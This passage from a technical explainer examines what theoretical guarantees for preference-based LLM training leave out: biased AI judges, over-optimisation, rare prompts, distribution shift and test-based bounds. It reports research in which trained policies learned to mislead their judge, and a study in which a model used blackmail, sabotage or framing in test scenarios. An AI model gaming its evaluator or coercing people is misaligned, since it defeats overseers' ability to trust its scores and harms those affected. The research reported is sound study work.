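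| Self-rewarding, Fu and colleagues | Lack of confidence in the model's own top response | Realizability; confidence and margin bounded in every round | $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples per round; influence of the starting model fades exponentially in $T$ |

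## What do the guarantees leave out when a model is trained and used?

Suppose one of these bounds is true and tight, and a trained policy predicts the annotators' votes with an average error of 0.01. The annotators may still prefer the wrong responses, most of the error may fall on a few prompts, and users may ask about things the training prompts did not cover. The developer may also have run a different algorithm from the one in the theorem.

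### A biased judge

In the theorems, the population is whoever labels the data. If an AI model does the labelling, the policy learns that model's preferences. Write the judge's score for a response as $r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)$, where $r^*$ is the score that people would give and $b$ is the judge's bias. Exact training on the judge's votes then gives

$$\pi_{\text{judge}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y|x)\,e^{\,b(x,y)/\beta}.$$

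Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to the score of every long response. It prefers the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, a bias that is easy to overlook. But at $\beta=0.1$, exact training makes the ratio of long to short responses 7.4 times what it is under the best policy. At $\beta=0.01$, the factor is 485 million. The performance gap is zero in both cases because the policy matches the judge's votes perfectly.

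Collecting more votes doesn't reveal the bias, since the votes depend only on the sum $r^*+b$. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for biases that depend on a feature of the response, such as its length. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed size of the bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Among fifteen judges, the bias towards long responses was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. Formatting may matter more than length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges and found that their style preferences, mostly for formatted text over plain prose, were far stronger than their preference for a position in the prompt. The best of nine methods for reducing bias brought agreement to only 71.0%.

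Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five current judges with human votes. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, and showed each one to every judge in both orders. The comparisons involve nine models, which form 36 pairs. For 23 pairs, the human votes show a clear winner:

| Judge | Agreement with votes ($\kappa$) | Pairs of models ranked differently from humans | Clear winners named correctly |
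|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 4 of 36 | 20 of 21 |

Cohen's $\kappa$ is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The second number in the last column is how many of the 23 pairs had a statistically significant winner according to the judge. The $\kappa$ values are low partly because the researchers removed human ties, so a judge's tie always counts as a disagreement. The rankings are less affected by the removal of ties because they average over many votes, but they still differ greatly between judges. Two small, cheap models came closest to the human ranking, which shows that their verdicts match the voters'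 preferences but not that they are more accurate.

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. On the 2,351 comparisons where the three cheapest judges all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Han and Kim warn that each comparison has one human vote, so an unusual voter can make every judge look wrong at once. By contrast, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that pooling several people's labels into one hides their disagreement and can make AI judges appear to match or surpass humans.

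A judge may also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from its model family, as *Preference Leakage* (2025) found. The size of such effects is disputed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026) report that models' measured preference for their own responses drops substantially with a better baseline.

### Training against the judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may be wrong about the responses that training produces. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true annotator. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained policies against those judges with reinforcement learning.

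The judges that scored a response without reasoning first agreed closely with the large model. The largest of them reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet by the end of training, most policies received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the large model's score for them had fallen. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

By contrast, policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also scored highly with the large model, but did so by misleading it. One such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a third model, GPT-4.1, was the judge.

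This is a coverage problem in the judge. The 0.88 is an average over responses that other models wrote before training, and training moved the policy to responses where the judge's error was large and favoured the policy. A theorem that assumes the judge's votes are correct cannot account for this error.

New labels in each round can correct such errors if the labels are right. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose labels were treated as correct, labelled new pairs of responses from the latest policy. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and the policy was trained against this smaller model.

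In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best results came from training the small reward model on the labels of all rounds together and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them. When each round continued from the latest policy and used a sample of the labels from all rounds, the policy did not recover from its early mistakes, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

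The improvement in this experiment depends on the labeller being the ground truth. The rounds corrected what the small reward model had failed to learn from its labels, but they could not have corrected errors in the labels themselves, which is the problem when a biased AI judge labels every round.

### Averages and rare prompts

An average error of 0.01 in predicted votes could mean an error of 1 on 1% of the prompts and no error on the rest. On that 1%, annotators would all prefer one response while the policy's implicit rewards predicted a unanimous vote for the other. If users send a million prompts a day, this affects 10,000 prompts.

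More generally, if a group of prompts makes up a share $g$ of the total, the average error within the group can be as large as $0.01/g$. For a language that accounts for 5% of prompts, the limit is 0.2. For medical questions that account for 1%, it is 1, which is the largest error possible, so the guarantee sets no useful limit. The phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" doesn't change this, because the probability is over random samples of training data, not over users.

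Stronger guarantees control the error in each group separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for AI judges with multicalibration, a correction that makes predicted probabilities accurate on average within each of many overlapping groups. The bound covers every group whose pattern of errors can be expressed with the available description of the data. The same correction could adjust the votes that a policy implies, but it would not change the text that the policy writes.

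### When the prompts change

The coverage coefficient in Theorem 4.5 accounts for a change in the distribution of responses but not of prompts, which come from the same distribution on both sides of the bound. *Direct Nash Optimization* explicitly excludes changes in the prompts, as is standard in the field.

If no prompt is more than $W$ times as common in use as in training, the average error in use is at most $W$ times the average error in training. But $W$ can be large. If tax questions make up 0.1% of the training prompts and 10% of what users ask, $W$ is at least 100, so with an average error of 0.01 in training, the limit on the average error in use is at least 1. If users ask something that never occurred in training, $W$ is infinite.

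A clear example of a fit that did not carry over comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on scenarios similar to the test:

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
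|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar data, in which the model more often explains its values | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |

Separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, did not show a matching improvement. A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score as much as the 85 million tokens did and gave the best overall result on the audits.

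Most of these experiments used supervised training on written examples instead of preferences, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. A bound that holds only for the training prompts would have covered the test for the model trained on similar scenarios, but would have guaranteed nothing there for the model trained on advice, which generalised better.

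Earlier training can also determine how a model behaves on new prompts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen.

Judges have the same difficulty with new inputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions were adjusted on a small set of software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set, it agreed 51.9% of the time.

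### The theorem and the program

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) illustrates how far the analysed algorithm can be from the one that produces the results. *Direct Nash Optimization* presents both and is open about the difference:

| | In the theorems | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Uniform over all responses | A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model |
| Quality of a response | Exact win rate against the current policy | GPT-4-Turbo's score from 0 to 6 |
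| Candidate responses | From any chosen samplers | Five from the current policy and one from GPT-4-Turbo |
| Training target for a pair | A probability between 27% and 73% | The winner always wins |
| Pairs used | All sampled pairs | Only pairs with a high-scoring winner and a clear margin |
| Final policy | Equal mixture of all rounds' policies | The single policy with the best validation result |

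The last row matters because only the mixture has a guarantee of approaching the Nash policy. The paper itself calls deploying this mixture unrealistic.

It offers another guarantee for single rounds. The ideal next policy maximises its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$, minus $\eta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The current policy itself would score exactly 1/2, since it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The maximum is therefore at least 1/2, and

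$$\mathcal P(\pi^\star_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

So each ideal policy beats the one before it. But this doesn't guarantee progress over several rounds when preferences are cyclic, because successive policies can return to where they started even though each one beats its predecessor.

The change of training target needs its own justification, because a target close to 100% requires a larger difference in reward than two win rates can have. *Direct Nash Optimization* points out that multiplying the rewards and the penalty weight by the same constant leaves the ideal update unchanged. To reach a target of 99%, the constant must be about 9 for a pair whose win rates differ by 0.5, and about 5 for a difference of 0.9. A larger penalty weight makes the theorem's bound worse, so the experiments use only pairs with a large margin. However,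 the margin is measured on GPT-4-Turbo's scoring scale, and nobody has checked how it relates to a difference in win rates.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its description. They write that this version "does not inherit these guarantees". GPT-4o served as annotator, source of the extra response and final judge. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Some of the gain came from components the theorem doesn't require. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, and leaving out pairs from earlier rounds lowered it by 9.9 points compared with a matched run. Each figure comes from a single run, and no experiment tested the mixture of policies.

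The practical method also had effects that a win rate against a strong model doesn't measure. In the original experiments, three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7.0% to 25.0%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. When Tsai and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B, the average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

### A guarantee from measurement

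A developer can also get a guarantee by testing the finished policy. The developer takes $n$ new prompts, has the policy and a fixed opponent answer each one, and asks a judge to compare the answers. The score $X_i$ is 1 if the policy wins on prompt $i$, 0 if it loses and 1/2 if they tie. If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the average score $\bar X$ is close to the true win rate $\mu$.

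Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier limited the error in a panel's vote share, shows how close. Its proof starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity exceeds $a$ times its average with probability at most $1/a$. Applying this to $e^{sn(\bar X-\mu)}$, for any $s>0$, gives

$$\Pr(\bar X-\mu\ge\epsilon)\;\le\;e^{-sn\epsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{s(X_i-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;e^{-sn\epsilon+ns^2/8}.$$

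Because the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The last step bounds the logarithm of one of these averages as a function of $s$. This function and its slope are zero at $s=0$. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so the function is at most $s^2/8$.

The exponent is smallest at $s=4\epsilon$, where it equals $-2n\epsilon^2$. Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so the total probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

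$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.0136. If the policy wins 60% of the comparisons, its true win rate is between 58.6% and 61.4% with 95% confidence.

The calculation doesn't assume realizability, the Bradley-Terry model or good coverage. The policy is fixed before the test, so the bound has to hold only for that policy, not every policy that training might have returned. Covering all of those policies added about $10^9$ to the numerator of the training bound for an adapter of the size used with iREPO. The test responses come from the policy itself, so no distribution shift needs correcting.

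If a developer tests ten policies on the same prompts and keeps the best, the developer has to divide $\delta$ among them, and the margin grows from 0.0136 to 0.0173. Smaller tests have much larger margins, such as 0.048 for the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0. The trained Llama model of Tsai and colleagues won 48.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o before the correction for length. That is within 0.048 of 50%, so the test cannot establish which of the two the judge prefers.

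Rare failures need a different calculation. If a policy fails independently with probability $p$ on each prompt, the probability of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. When 10,000 prompts produce no failure, $p$ is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. A policy that handles a million prompts a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

The guarantee covers only the judge and the prompts in the test. The 8-billion-parameter model that learned to mislead judges could have passed such a test with a precisely measured win rate of about 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate. In the simplest case, suppose a judge accepts 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If it accepts 55% of all responses, the true share $p$ of good ones satisfies $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.55$, so $p$ is 50%. The correction doubles the margin of error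 here and is sensitive to the assumed rates. If the judge accepts 35% of bad responses instead of 30%, $p$ is only 44%. The developer has to estimate these rates from human labels on responses like those in the test.

Having people judge the whole test avoids this problem. At the prices Le and colleagues list, 10,000 human votes would cost about \$3,000, while reducing the annotator term of their bound to 0.01 would cost millions of dollars.

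### What a bound can do that a test cannot

A test compares the policy with an opponent that the developer can run, so it does not measure the distance from the best policy, which nobody can sample from. It also does not show what to change. A win rate of 48% could be due to noisy votes, too few pairs or a sampler that rarely produces good responses, and each of these has its own term in a performance-gap bound.

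*Direct Nash Optimization* used its bound to choose a sampler. The coverage coefficient is smallest when the training responses come from a policy close to the ideal next one. Rejection sampling from the current policy can produce such responses, but the extra sampling roughly cancels the benefit of better coverage, so the paper sampled directly from the current policy. In its experiments, three rounds of this reached a win rate of 25.0%, while four passes of DPO over a fixed dataset reached 18.2%. Coverage bounds also led to the new penalty in $\chi$PO, and an analysis of convergence rates led to the mixed sampler of Shi and colleagues.

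Such suggestions still need testing. The theory behind DNO favours pairs with a large margin, and an early experiment was consistent with this, with DPO reaching a win rate of 11.6% on 42,000 filtered pairs and 9.6% on all 63,000. But when Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum margin from one to five points, the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points, with no clear trend. Their result gives no support for making the margin as large as possible. They did not test training without a filter, so it does not show whether filtering helps at all.

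Before paying for a plan, developers can also use theory to show that it will fail. If they suspect that a judge favours long responses, for example, buying another million of its verdicts would not separate any such bias from the quality of the responses. The money would be better spent on a smaller number of human votes.
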